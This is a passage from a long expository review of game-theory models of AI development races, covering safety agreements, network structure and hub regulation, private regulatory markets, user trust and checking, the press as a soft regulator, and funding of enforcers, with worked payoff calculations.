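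Song and Han then compared two kinds of reward. A strict rule rewarded only signatories who cooperated, and a flexible rule rewarded all signatories who did not defect, including those who left. The strict rule produced more cooperation because the flexible rule let players sign, collect the reward and leave. The flexible rule sometimes gave a higher total payoff, when leaving was a good option and the budget was small.

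The freedom to refuse at the start, by contrast, can help cooperation. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, considered penalties that are strong enough to sustain cooperation once it is common, but not strong enough to rule out a population of defectors. With these penalties, optional participation always leads to cooperation in the end, whereas under compulsory participation the outcome depends on where the population starts. Together, the two papers suggest that participants should be free to decline an agreement but should find it hard to leave once they have joined.

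A company in an AI race would be more likely to withdraw from the agreement than to drop out of the race. A signatory that withdrew and switched to UNSAFE one round before its rival reacted would win by the same half step as before, without breaking any promise. A notice period could prevent this if the company had to stay SAFE until its rival was free to respond. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that real AI companies revise their safety commitments unilaterally, which leaves them more freedom than such a notice period would.

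### More than two developers

Han and colleagues model agreements between two developers. They expect the same qualitative results with more developers, but leave larger agreements to future work. The derivation above extends to N developers if the agreement takes effect only when all of them sign. If anyone refuses, everyone plays UNSAFE, so, ignoring the commitment cost, committers are again risk-dominant over open non-committers whenever an all-SAFE group earns more than an all-UNSAFE one.

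Getting everyone to sign is harder in larger races. If half the population is willing, a committer's only rival in a race of two is willing half the time, but all four rivals in a race of five are willing only about 6% of the time. With a risk of 0.6, β = 1 and no commitment cost, a lone committer takes over a population of open non-committers about 26% of the time with two developers per race and about 3% with five, which is still above the 1% expected by chance.

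An agreement among only some developers would be easier to reach, but it would fail in this model because one UNSAFE outsider would beat all the SAFE signatories and take the whole prize. A single holdout can therefore either cancel the agreement or profit from it, which gives the holdout a lot of bargaining power that the model leaves out.

### Violations that nobody sees

Real violations may take longer to find than the single round the model allows, and a late sanction can be useless. Suppose an institution slows a violator by one step per round once it discovers the breach. An unsanctioned violator finishes in 67 rounds. By round 50 it has completed 75 steps and its SAFE rival 50, so if the sanction starts then, the two finish at the same time. If it starts later, the violator still wins. With the efficient peer sanction, which also slows the honest signatory, the cutoff is about round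 36.

Suppose the institution discovers a breach either immediately or not at all. The chance of discovery then has to be at least about 45% at a risk of 0.4, and 17% at a risk of 0.6, to stop a lone false committer from earning more than the honest committers around it. Monitoring has to be best at the lower end of the dilemma zone, where a violator is least likely to suffer a setback. These calculations, which are also not in the paper, suggest that moderately good inspections could be enough if they come early.

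### Who enforces the agreement

The institution in the race model costs nothing, never makes a mistake and favours neither side. In Han's later model, the signatories' fee helps to maintain the institution. But deciding who pays for enforcement is itself a social dilemma, as he notes, because a developer would like the institution to exist and its rivals to fund it.

Han also argues that prior agreements prevent abusive sanctions, because they make clear what everyone has promised, and only those who promised can be punished. This is true for developers who never signed, but signatories are more exposed, because a rival could falsely accuse them in order to slow them down. Neither model includes a strategy of false accusation.

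Clear terms would reduce that risk. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* points out that legal commitments usually specify more precisely what counts as keeping a promise. A court can also order someone to deliver what they promised, instead of only punishing them for failing to. It could, for example, require an AI developer to complete the promised tests before releasing a system, which deals with the danger more directly than a slowdown does.

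Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary contracts could enforce safety agreements. In contrast, they say the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share very large profits with society, would need substantial new legal infrastructure. But they also expect an AI race to be global and the enforcing institution to be international. A contract is much less useful if the violator is in a country whose courts will not enforce it, so the two proposals probably differ less than Han and colleagues suggest.

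### Being unsafe with outsiders

The scheme depends on its most questionable assumption, that honest committers stop playing SAFE when a rival refuses to sign. If they stayed SAFE, open non-committers would beat them just as they beat ordinary SAFE developers. Committers would then be risk-dominant only above a risk of about 0.78, and the dilemma zone would be as large as it is without commitments.

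Han and colleagues tested a version in which some signatories stay SAFE whether or not there is an agreement, and found similar levels of safety. However, the punishing committers in that version still play UNSAFE against non-signers, so the threat remains.

The threat would be hard to carry out in practice. A company usually develops one leading system at a time and either tests it properly or does not, so it cannot be SAFE towards a rival that signed and UNSAFE towards another that refused. A regulator would also be unlikely to approve a safety agreement that let members drop their precautions whenever a competitor stayed out.

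Signatories could pressure non-signers in other ways, such as by refusing to share research with them. If this slowed non-signers enough, signatories could stay SAFE and still compete with them. But refusing to sign would then carry a penalty at every level of risk, including levels at which the developers would earn more by being UNSAFE, so the sanction could again over-regulate.

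## 2020–2022: making a few well-connected developers safe

Sanctions, rewards and commitments have to reach every developer who might otherwise play UNSAFE. A regulator's job would be much easier if it could make a few developers SAFE and rely on the rest to copy them. This is unlikely to work in the standard set-up, because any two developers are equally likely to meet and none is more prominent than another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Theodor Cimpeanu, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, drops that assumption. The first version appeared in December 2020, and *Scientific Reports* published the paper in February 2022.

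### Races on a network

Each developer is now linked to certain others, its neighbours, and races only them. Every link is a separate two-player race under the baseline rules, and a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. Developers copy only their neighbours, using the Fermi rule with β = 1. The only two strategies are always SAFE and always UNSAFE.

Cimpeanu and colleagues started with 100 developers all linked to each other, which reproduces the standard set-up. They then placed 1,024 developers on a square lattice, where each races its four neighbours. Finally, they built *scale-free networks* of 1,000 developers. Developers still have four links on average, but the share with k links falls roughly as 1/k³, so most have very few and a handful of *hubs* have dozens.

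The scale-free networks grow in one of two ways. In the first, developers join one at a time and link to two existing developers, preferring those that already have many links. In the second, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This creates many triangles, so a developer's rivals are often each other's rivals too.

The results come from simulation because the usual formulas don't apply when some players have more links than others. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) showed that the standard comparison of fixation probabilities is not valid in such networks. A new strategy's chance of taking over then depends on where in the network it first appears.

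### Lattices change little, hubs change more

The lattice gave almost the same results as the fully connected population. In short races, a little SAFE behaviour appeared near the top of the dilemma zone, where the fully connected population had shown none, and giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four made no real difference.

Scale-free networks reduced UNSAFE behaviour in much of the dilemma zone, and those with many triangles reduced it most. The improvement was greatest at high risk, such as p_r = 0.65 or 0.78. The network did not help near the bottom of the zone, where Cimpeanu and colleagues still see a need for regulation.

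Hubs matter because a developer's payoff is the sum of what it earns from all its races. The following figures are not in the paper but apply its rules to the usual example, with s = 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.5. At a risk of 0.5, a SAFE hub with 49 UNSAFE neighbours and one SAFE neighbour loses 49 races, earning 1.8 from each, and earns 51 from the other, for a total of about 139. An UNSAFE neighbour with two links, one to the hub and one to another UNSAFE developer, earns about 114. The neighbour therefore tends to copy the hub, even though the hub loses nearly all its races.

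Developers copy UNSAFE hubs for the same reason. The difference appears once the neighbours have switched, because a SAFE hub then races SAFE rivals and an UNSAFE hub races UNSAFE ones. If two such hubs compare themselves, the one that earns more in total usually wins. Leaving aside the race between the hubs themselves, the totals are:

| p_r | SAFE hub with 50 SAFE neighbours | UNSAFE hub with 50 UNSAFE neighbours | Links a SAFE hub needs to earn more than that UNSAFE hub |
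|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,550 | 3,443 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 2,550 | 1,913 | 38 |
| 0.65 | 2,550 | 1,339 | 27 |
| 0.78 | 2,550 | 842 | 17 |

The outcome of a contest between equal hubs therefore depends on whether an all-SAFE group earns more than an all-UNSAFE one. The two earn the same at the lower boundary of the dilemma zone, and just above it the SAFE hub's advantage is so small that a slightly larger UNSAFE hub can beat it. This fits the simulations, where the network helped most at high risk.

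Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found a similar change in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. On networks with hubs, the population as a whole behaved as if it were playing a coordination game, in which a temporary intervention can be enough.

In long races, scale-free networks made UNSAFE more common, mostly where this raised the average payoff. But UNSAFE also persisted at some levels of risk where SAFE would have yielded a higher payoff.

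### The advantage comes from the number of races

Cimpeanu and colleagues repeated the simulations with each developer's total payoff divided by its number of links. The benefit of scale-free networks almost disappeared, and in part of the long race the results were worse than on a lattice. A hub's influence therefore comes from running many races rather than from doing better in each one.

Masuda had reached the same conclusion in a simpler game in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*. Two cooperators earned 1 each, two defectors earned nothing, and every player paid a fee for each link. When all players had the same number of links, the fee made no difference. On a scale-free network, a fee above about 0.24 started to reduce the benefit to cooperation, and a fee of 1 eliminated it. Hubs then had negative payoffs on many of their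 links, and they began to copy their less connected neighbours instead of being copied by them.

There is still an argument for adding payoffs up instead of averaging them. *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* points out that well-connected people and organisations are usually richer, and that averaging removes too much of this advantage. A company that sells in 50 markets earns more than one that sells in two, and others may well copy it for that reason. But the race model also lets a hub run 50 races, all at full speed. A real company would have to divide its staff and computing power among them, so it would be closer to the averaged version, where the benefit disappears.

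The model may also understate how much a disaster could hurt a hub. It applies the setback to each race separately, so an UNSAFE hub that suffers a disaster in one race keeps its winnings from the other 49. If a single disaster could ruin the whole company, and the risk were 0.1 in each of 50 independent races, an UNSAFE hub would have only about a 0.5% chance of surviving. Large companies would then have a strong reason of their own to be careful.

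### Fixing the hubs as SAFE

Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers permanently SAFE, whatever those developers or their neighbours earned, and called them safety zealots. They started with the developer that had the most links and worked down until they had fixed the top 10% this way.

In a short race at p_r = 0.5, inside the dilemma zone, UNSAFE behaviour fell sharply as the researchers fixed the hubs as SAFE. It fell less as they moved on to developers with a moderate number of links, and then levelled off. When they fixed the same 10% of developers in reverse order, with the largest hubs last, the sharp fall did not occur.

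At p_r = 0.1, where UNSAFE gives a higher average payoff, the same intervention had a much more gradual effect, and most developers who were not fixed stayed UNSAFE. This makes acting on a few hubs attractive to a regulator who doesn't know the risk, since it does a lot of good when the risk is higher and limited harm when it is low. There is still some harm at low risk, because fixed hubs pull some of their neighbours towards SAFE.

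Fixing too few hubs as SAFE didn't work. In one test, Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed a tenth of the high-degree developers and gave them either more speed or so much money that their neighbours would always want to copy them. Either change helped only slightly. The speed bonus was worth 200 per round, which is small for a hub that can already earn over 2,000. The money was practically unlimited, but it went only to the hub. A neighbour that copies the hub becomes SAFE without becoming rich, so developers further away have no new reason to copy it.

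A long race can tip much more easily. Making the single largest hub SAFE, one developer in 1,000, was usually enough to turn the whole population SAFE. This happened at a risk of 0.3, where SAFE is the better outcome, and also at 0.1, where it is not. With the detection probability of 0.6 used in these runs, the payoffs per race at a risk of 0.1 are:

| | against SAFE | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
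| SAFE | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| UNSAFE | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With inspections this frequent, SAFE earns more than UNSAFE against either kind of rival, so without hubs, imitation would lead to SAFE anyway. This would lower the average payoff by about 13%, another case of over-regulation in a long race. UNSAFE hubs can hold out because their many links keep them richer than their neighbours. Fixing the largest hub as SAFE replaces the strongest holdout with a rich SAFE developer.

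The simulations probably exaggerate how completely one SAFE developer can convert the others, because developers in them imitate each other but never try a strategy at random. If one developer is permanently SAFE, the population can't become all UNSAFE, so it can only settle when every developer is SAFE. If developers sometimes tried UNSAFE again, as they do in the earlier models, the population would never settle completely.

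A regulator would also need a way to keep a hub SAFE. At a risk of 0.5 in a short race, a SAFE hub with 50 SAFE neighbours earns 2,550 and would earn 3,780 if it switched to UNSAFE. Its income would fall to about 1,900 once the neighbours had copied it, so a far-sighted hub might stay SAFE voluntarily, but developers in this model don't look ahead. Han's 2022 overview lists the effect of combining networks with incentives or commitments as an open question.

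### Whether people copy successful neighbours

All of this depends on developers copying neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the idea by putting 625 people on a lattice and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

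Cooperation started at around 60% and fell to around 30% on both networks. Players ignored how much their neighbours earned. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, but those who had just defected showed no such tendency. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), which reviews four large experiments of this kind, also reports that subjects did not imitate better-performing neighbours.

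The 2012 experiment is a weaker test of hubs than its title suggests. Players saw each neighbour's payoff per link, so they could not easily see that a well-connected neighbour was richer overall. The race model predicts almost no network effect when payoffs are averaged this way. The network also had few hubs, and the largest had only 16 links. But the finding that people ignored payoffs is a more serious problem, because it concerns the imitation rule itself. Companies may watch their rivals' profits more closely than volunteers do, though none of these experiments tested companies.

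If developers respond to their neighbours' actions and not their neighbours' earnings, a SAFE hub can still have influence because many others see it. But each of them would count it as only one neighbour among several, and its wealth would not increase its influence.

### A handful of leading laboratories

The scale-free simulations have 1,000 developers, far more than there are at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), which so far covers only US companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing power in 2025–2026. These five compete with one another, so the network among them looks like the fully connected one, in which every developer has the same number of links.

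Fixing developers as SAFE helps least in that case. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that making 10% of a fully connected population permanently SAFE had very little effect on the rest. Suppose five developers all race each other with the same payoffs and a risk of 0.5. If four are permanently SAFE, each of them earns about 155, while the fifth earns about 302 by being UNSAFE. The fifth would earn less than the others only if the risk were above about 0.74, so below that level the regulator would have to bind all five.

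Anthropic is a small, recent example of a leading developer slowing down first. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it wants other companies to do the same. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but supporting rules for everyone is different from slowing down alone. A delay of some weeks is also much weaker than being permanently SAFE. The announcement is less than a week old, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will follow.

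Hubs make more sense if the network includes the many smaller developers around the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If smaller companies imitate the leaders' safety practices, regulating the leaders could improve behaviour well beyond them. But links in the evolutionary model join rivals for the same prize, and many small companies are customers that build products on the large laboratories' AI models. They may copy or inherit their supplier's practices for reasons unrelated to a race.

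Regulating the hubs is therefore a reasonable way to reach the rest of the industry once the leading laboratories are SAFE. It offers little help with the race among the leaders, where the largest prizes and probably much of the danger are. Cimpeanu and colleagues say that regulators need to investigate the real network carefully before relying on its structure. They also suggest making the network more uneven to ease the race, but this needs more evidence because the benefit depends heavily on whether a developer's influence grows with the number of its races.

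## 2023–2026: regulators, users and the press as players with their own incentives

In the earlier models, someone always enforces the rules. Neither the institution that slows violators nor the regulator that keeps hubs SAFE considers whether enforcement is worth the cost. From 2023, Han and a growing group of co-authors treated enforcers as players who copy whichever strategy earns the most, and later added users and the press. Nearly all of these models have the same difficulty. When enforcement succeeds, there are no violations left to find, so the enforcer has no reason to continue unless someone pays for enforcement even when nothing is going wrong.

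### A market for private regulators

Bova and colleagues built their model on *regulatory markets*, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. A government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators to check whether AI companies meet them. Every company must use one of these regulators. Competition is meant to lead the regulators to invent better tests than a government could.

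In the model, a regulator chooses between high-quality and low-quality checking. High-quality checking needs skilled staff and expensive tools, so a high-quality regulator loses 1 for each company it oversees, before any government payment. In the main example, it detects an UNSAFE company 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator breaks even and detects nothing. Regulators slow the companies they catch to half the speed of a SAFE developer.

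Companies see the regulator's choice before they make their own. Some always play SAFE and some always play UNSAFE. Others are conditional, playing SAFE under a high-quality regulator and UNSAFE under a low-quality one.

This example assumes a short race with a prize of 100 per round, s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, and ignores ordinary income. Under a low-quality regulator, UNSAFE earns more whatever the rival does. It earns 60 rather than 49 if the rival is SAFE, and 30 rather than −1 if the rival is UNSAFE. Under a high-quality regulator, an UNSAFE company's payoff against a SAFE rival falls from 60 to 44. It escapes detection 40% of the time, which is worth 24 after allowing for setbacks. Otherwise the regulator slows it down, but it still has a one-in-three chance of the prize, which is worth 20. SAFE now earns more whatever the rival does, with 49 rather than 44 against a SAFE rival and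 39 rather than 19 against an UNSAFE one.

Good checking would therefore make this race safe, but no regulator will do it at a loss.

### Why paying for catches undermines itself

A government could pay regulators a *bounty* for each UNSAFE company they catch, which looks efficient because the government pays only for results. Bova and colleagues compared this with a *vigilant incentive*, which pays each regulator unless it misses a violation. If both companies in a race are UNSAFE, a regulator with a 60% chance of catching each one has a 36% chance (0.6²) of catching both and keeping its payment.

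With a payment of 1.2 per company, regulators earn:

| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always SAFE | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always UNSAFE | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty of 1.2, regulators always earn more from low-quality checking. Even when every company is UNSAFE, they would collect the bounty only 60% of the time, too rarely to cover the cost of high-quality checking. A bounty above 1.67 would cover that cost when every company is UNSAFE, and regulators would switch to high-quality checking. Companies would then become SAFE or conditional, leaving regulators nothing to catch, and regulators would return to low-quality checking. No bounty of any size rewards high-quality checking of conditional companies, because they are SAFE whenever a high-quality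 regulator is watching.

In the simulations with the bounty, no regulator invested in high quality, and companies behaved as if there were no regulatory market. Bova and colleagues expect that regulators who have stopped improving their checks will overlook new risks, as credit rating agencies did before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They add that bounties tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. A reputation system could have the same faults if regulators built their reputations mainly by exposing companies.

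The vigilant incentive works because it pays for deterrence. If companies are conditional, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a low-quality one lets UNSAFE companies through and earns nothing. In general, the payment g has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where r_l and r_h are the profits from low and high quality before the payment, and p_l is the low-quality detection rate. In the example, g must be above 1. If low-quality regulators caught half of all violators, it would have to be above 1.33, since they would sometimes keep the payment too.

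The table also shows two weaknesses. If companies are always SAFE, low-quality regulators earn 1.2 and high-quality ones only 0.2, so regulators shift to low quality and UNSAFE companies can return. If companies are always UNSAFE, a regulator that improves its checks is worse off, so good checking has trouble getting started. It starts in the model because always-UNSAFE and conditional companies behave identically under low-quality regulators, so conditional companies can spread by chance, which makes better checking worthwhile. Consistent with both weaknesses, many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone choose high quality in the simulations.

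### How good the checks need to be

The best detection rate in this model, about 0.6, can be derived from the companies' payoffs. Ignoring the small cost of precautions, SAFE is risk-dominant under a high-quality regulator with detection rate p_h if

(1 − p_r)·s < (½ + p_h/3) / (1 − p_h + (1 − p_h²)/2).

SAFE companies earn more collectively when (1 − p_r)·s is below 1, where p_r is the risk and s is the speed advantage. The two conditions agree when the right-hand side equals 1, which happens at p_h = 0.61 for any speed advantage. Small errors matter a good deal. For example, when s = 1.5, SAFE is collectively better if the risk is above 0.33.

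| Detection rate | Companies choose SAFE above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

The right rate also depends on the penalty. By the same calculation, it is 0.45 if regulators stop violators completely and 0.73 if they only slow violators to the speed of a SAFE company. Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could bar a powerful company from a market, so they prefer the half-speed penalty.

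Nobody knows what detection rate real regulators would achieve. Bova and colleagues expect it to be low for new technologies. They recommend aiming for the highest rate possible and softening the penalty if detection turns out to be too good. That seems sensible, since a government can change a penalty more easily than the quality of a test.

### When checking does not deter

At low risk, companies may stay UNSAFE even under a good regulator. A private regulator then loses 0.57 from high-quality checking, so it stops. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful failsafe, because companies in the innovation zone earn more if all are UNSAFE.

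They compared this with constant checking by the government itself, which removed the dilemma zone entirely but caused large losses at low risk. At a risk of 0.1, for example, two UNSAFE companies earn 67.5 each if nobody checks and about 43 each under constant high-quality checks. The checks reduce their payoffs by over a third without making either company SAFE.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, since it assumes that only a private regulator can stop when checking does no good. A public agency that reviewed its own results could also stop. Private regulators also lose this failsafe if the government pays them too much. With a payment above about 2.8, high-quality checking is profitable even when every company is UNSAFE, so regulators would continue to punish companies they cannot deter.

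Bova and colleagues found that regulatory markets did significantly more good if the model included harm to outsiders, for instance harm equal to 20% of the benefit society gets from having the technology early. Larger harm would justify both higher detection rates and higher payments.

The market doesn't make this adjustment because neither companies nor private regulators bear the harm. In the earlier example where outsiders lose nine times the prize, SAFE is better for society when the risk is above about 3%. With a detection rate of 0.6, however, companies choose SAFE only when the risk is above 35%. Between those levels, companies stay UNSAFE and private regulators stop checking, although society needs the checks. Raising the detection rate to about 0.73 would close the gap, so the government has to estimate the harm to outsiders and set its targets to reflect it.

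In early 2023, Bova and colleagues supposed, for the sake of argument, that language models carried a risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. These values would put most cases outside the dilemma zone, and a regulatory market would mainly over-regulate. But with a speed advantage of 4, outside harm worth only half the prize would lower the threshold for SAFE from 75% to 50%.

### Who checks the regulators

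In this model, UNSAFE companies are punished with a loss of speed, and a regulator that misses a violation loses its payment. The government pays the regulator and could raise the money from taxpayers, AI companies or users. Unlike a bounty, the payment for vigilance continues when every company is SAFE.

The government also needs to learn about violations that its regulators missed, and in the model it always does. If it instead discovers a miss with probability q, a low-quality regulator overseeing conditional companies keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and a high-quality regulator earns more only if g is above 1/q. A government that finds half of the misses has to pay more than 2 per company. One that finds a tenth of them has to pay more than 10, or ten times what good checking costs. This extension is not in the paper, but it supports the paper's argument that regulatory markets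 complement a government's own monitoring and can't replace it.

Collusion is another danger. Companies would probably pay more to regulators they expect to be lenient, and when the prize is large, they could offer more than the government pays. Bova and colleagues leave collusion out of the model. They argue that a powerful company would find it harder to win over many regulators than one, but they also warn that a captured regulator could be worse than none, because it could discourage governments from acting when they most need to.

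### Users who trust only regulators that do their job

Governments can reward good regulators with payments. Users can also reward them, if regulators' funding depends on whether people adopt the technology. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as separate populations, whose members imitate their most successful peers.

Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. In the main example, a user gains 4 from safe AI, a developer gains 4 from a sale, and a regulator receives 4 in funding for each adoption. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5. A regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5, and imposing the fine costs the regulator 0.5.

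In the baseline version, users can't tell good regulators from bad ones. Write x for the share of users who adopt and y for the share of developers who are SAFE. A regulator's gain from enforcing is

−c_R − 0.5·x(1 − y),

where c_R is the basic cost of enforcement. This is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop being SAFE. Raising the fine does not help, because nobody imposes it. Users still adopt if unsafe AI is better for them than no AI, and otherwise they stay away.

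Alalawi and colleagues first tried a bounty for catching UNSAFE developers. Suppose all users adopt the technology, enforcement costs 0.5 and the bounty exceeds the cost of fining by 1.5. Regulators then gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are UNSAFE. As developers become SAFE, regulators stop checking and unsafe development returns. Some simulations repeated this cycle endlessly, with users trusting the technology throughout.

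The second remedy was *conditional trust*, under which users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does not enforce the rules now loses its funding. Without any reward for catches, its gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + 4x − 0.5·x(1 − y).

If all developers are SAFE and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains whenever more than one user in eight is willing to adopt on these terms. It therefore has a reason to keep enforcing after violations stop, as it does under the vigilant incentive. At this cost, conditional trust led to safe development and wide adoption even without a bounty.

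When enforcement costs 5, the funding of 4 no longer covers it, so regulators enforce only if they also receive a large reward for catching violations, and even then the population cycles between strategies. If unsafe AI harms users, safety and adoption never emerge. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, conditional trust leaves users worse off than blind adoption would, because they refuse a product that would have benefited them.

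In this model, developers pay the fines, and adoption funds the regulators, for example through a tax on AI sales. Enforcement cost also matters in *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), where government regulators turned to inaction as regulation became more expensive, though direct benefits from regulating and damage to their reputation from failing to do so encouraged them to act. Regulating the most advanced AI could realistically be expensive, because testing it requires scarce experts and a great deal of computing power.

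### Users who do the checking

Users can trust regulators conditionally only if someone tells them which regulators are good. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users check the developer's behaviour themselves, though checking subtracts from their payoff. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the model defines trust as checking less often.

Some users always adopt and some never do. Others adopt at first, check every round, and stop using the product if they find it unsafe. Users with a more trusting version of this strategy check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row and then check only a quarter of the time, which cuts the cost of checking by more than half. Those with a distrustful version similarly check less often after three unsafe rounds. The model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty on UNSAFE developers, with no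 incentives of its own.

A few careful users can make SAFE development more profitable than UNSAFE, even when the penalty for being UNSAFE is small. If a sale is worth 4 per round, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1, a SAFE developer earns 3.5 per round from each user willing to adopt. An UNSAFE developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first round. If every user is willing to adopt at first, SAFE earns more as long as at least about 11% of them check.

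But each user would rather leave the checking to others. In the simulations, when the cost of checking was low, developers became SAFE and careful users remained common. At a checking cost of 0.5, against a benefit of 4 from safe AI, the population cycled: users stopped checking once developers were SAFE, developers became UNSAFE, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, checking did not recover. Developers became UNSAFE, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

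If the penalty for unsafe development is larger than the cost of safety, users don't need to check, because developers earn more by playing SAFE even if everyone adopts blindly. Bashir and colleagues proved that safe development with universal adoption is stable only in this case. However, if unsafe AI harms users, a population with no adoption and no safety is also stable, whatever the penalty. A strong penalty can therefore protect a market that already works, but may not repair one that has collapsed. Relying on penalties also brings back the assumption that someone reliably imposes them.

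The result depends on how users and developers learn. Bashir and colleagues repeated the analysis with both groups learning by trial and error instead of imitation. When they tried a random strategy 1% of the time, safe development survived a checking cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. When they did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still SAFE at a cost of 2. Constant experimentation keeps a few checkers in the population, which is often enough to sustain safe development. The usual assumption that such experimentation, or mutation, is rare may therefore make safety look more fragile than it is.

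### When the press can replace a regulator

Most people will not inspect an AI system themselves, but they may read about an inspection by someone else. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) left the government out of their model. Developers face no fines and lose only the customers driven away by bad coverage. They cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI, after an investigation by the news site Vox, dropped contract terms that barred departing employees from criticising it.

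Users can always adopt a developer's AI, never adopt it, or follow one of two news sources. The good source investigates developers and is right with probability q, usually 0.9, but users give up some payoff to follow it. The bad source is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. A user gains 0.4 from adopting safe AI and loses 0.8 from adopting unsafe AI, and the developer gains 0.4 from each sale.

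If everyone follows the good source, and its accuracy is q, a SAFE developer makes a sale with probability q and an UNSAFE one with probability 1 − q. Being SAFE is then more profitable if safety costs less than (2q − 1) × 0.4. This limit is 0.32 at 90% accuracy, 0.16 at 70% and zero at 50%. Even if every developer is SAFE, following a source with 90% accuracy brings a user only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so if the information costs more than that, the user would do better not to use AI at all. The simulations gave similar limits, about 0.25 for the cost of safety and about 0.35 for the price of information.

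Within those limits, good journalism reduces the demand for it. At an information cost of 0.05, the payoffs imply that users do best to consult the good source when between 30% and 88% of developers are SAFE. Above 88%, users do better to adopt without checking the news, and unsafe development then returns. Below 30%, they do best to avoid AI. The simulations also showed users cycling between consulting the news and adopting everything.

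They also showed how a market can fail to recover. With a safety cost of 0.2 and an equal mix of the four user strategies, a population that began with 50% SAFE developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed into no safety and no adoption. SAFE developers earn less than UNSAFE ones until about 63% of users follow the good source, so their share falls at first in both cases. In the second, it probably falls too far before enough users have switched. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to collapse. In smaller simulated populations where players sometimes tried a random strategy, safety could recover even from a start with no SAFE developers and no adopters.

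The press also has its own incentives. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, commentators decide whether to pay for an investigation or to guess. They gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. An investigation is worthwhile if

(share of users who follow the advice) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reputation at stake) > cost of investigating,

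where the reputation at stake is the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong. If guesses are wrong half the time and the reputation at stake is 2, a commentator will pay 0.5 for an investigation when more than half of users follow the advice. At a cost of 5, the reputation at stake would have to be above 10 even if everyone followed it. When the stakes were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

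Balabanova and colleagues also asked whether the press should investigate developers or regulators. When reporting on developers was reliably factual, users could avoid unsafe products directly, and safe development spread without a formal regulator. Factual reporting on regulators gave users the information they needed for conditional trust, and it worked over a wide range of conditions. But it still relied on regulators to enforce the rules, so it failed when enforcement was very expensive and unsafe AI was still slightly useful. Reporting on developers therefore looks more promising where regulation is weak or costly.

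In both media models, the press works through customers who want to protect themselves. If an AI product serves its user well but harms other people, accurate reporting gives a self-interested user no reason to stop using it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues exclude such harms and expect government enforcement to be needed as well.

### Paying the enforcers

An institution with money to spend on safety can pay those who behave well or those who enforce good behaviour. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in a general prisoner's dilemma. Besides ordinary cooperators and defectors, the model includes cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors and others who do so to reward cooperators. An outside institution can pay or fine any of these groups.

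In the AI race model, ordinary SAFE developers can replace punishers by chance, because the two earn the same once everyone is SAFE. In Nguyen and colleagues' game, a payment to punishers makes them earn more than ordinary cooperators, so they keep spreading among cooperators even when there is nobody to punish. If ordinary cooperators receive the same payment, the two earn the same again.

In simulations with 10,000 players on a lattice, cooperation rose most when payments went to punishers, or to punishers and rewarders together. Payments to ordinary cooperators had little effect. When punishers gave up 0.6 to take 1 or less from a defector, cooperation died out no matter who received the payments. When they took 3, payments to punishers sustained much more cooperation. Fining punishers or rewarders, as a government might if it disapproved of private enforcement, reduced cooperation.

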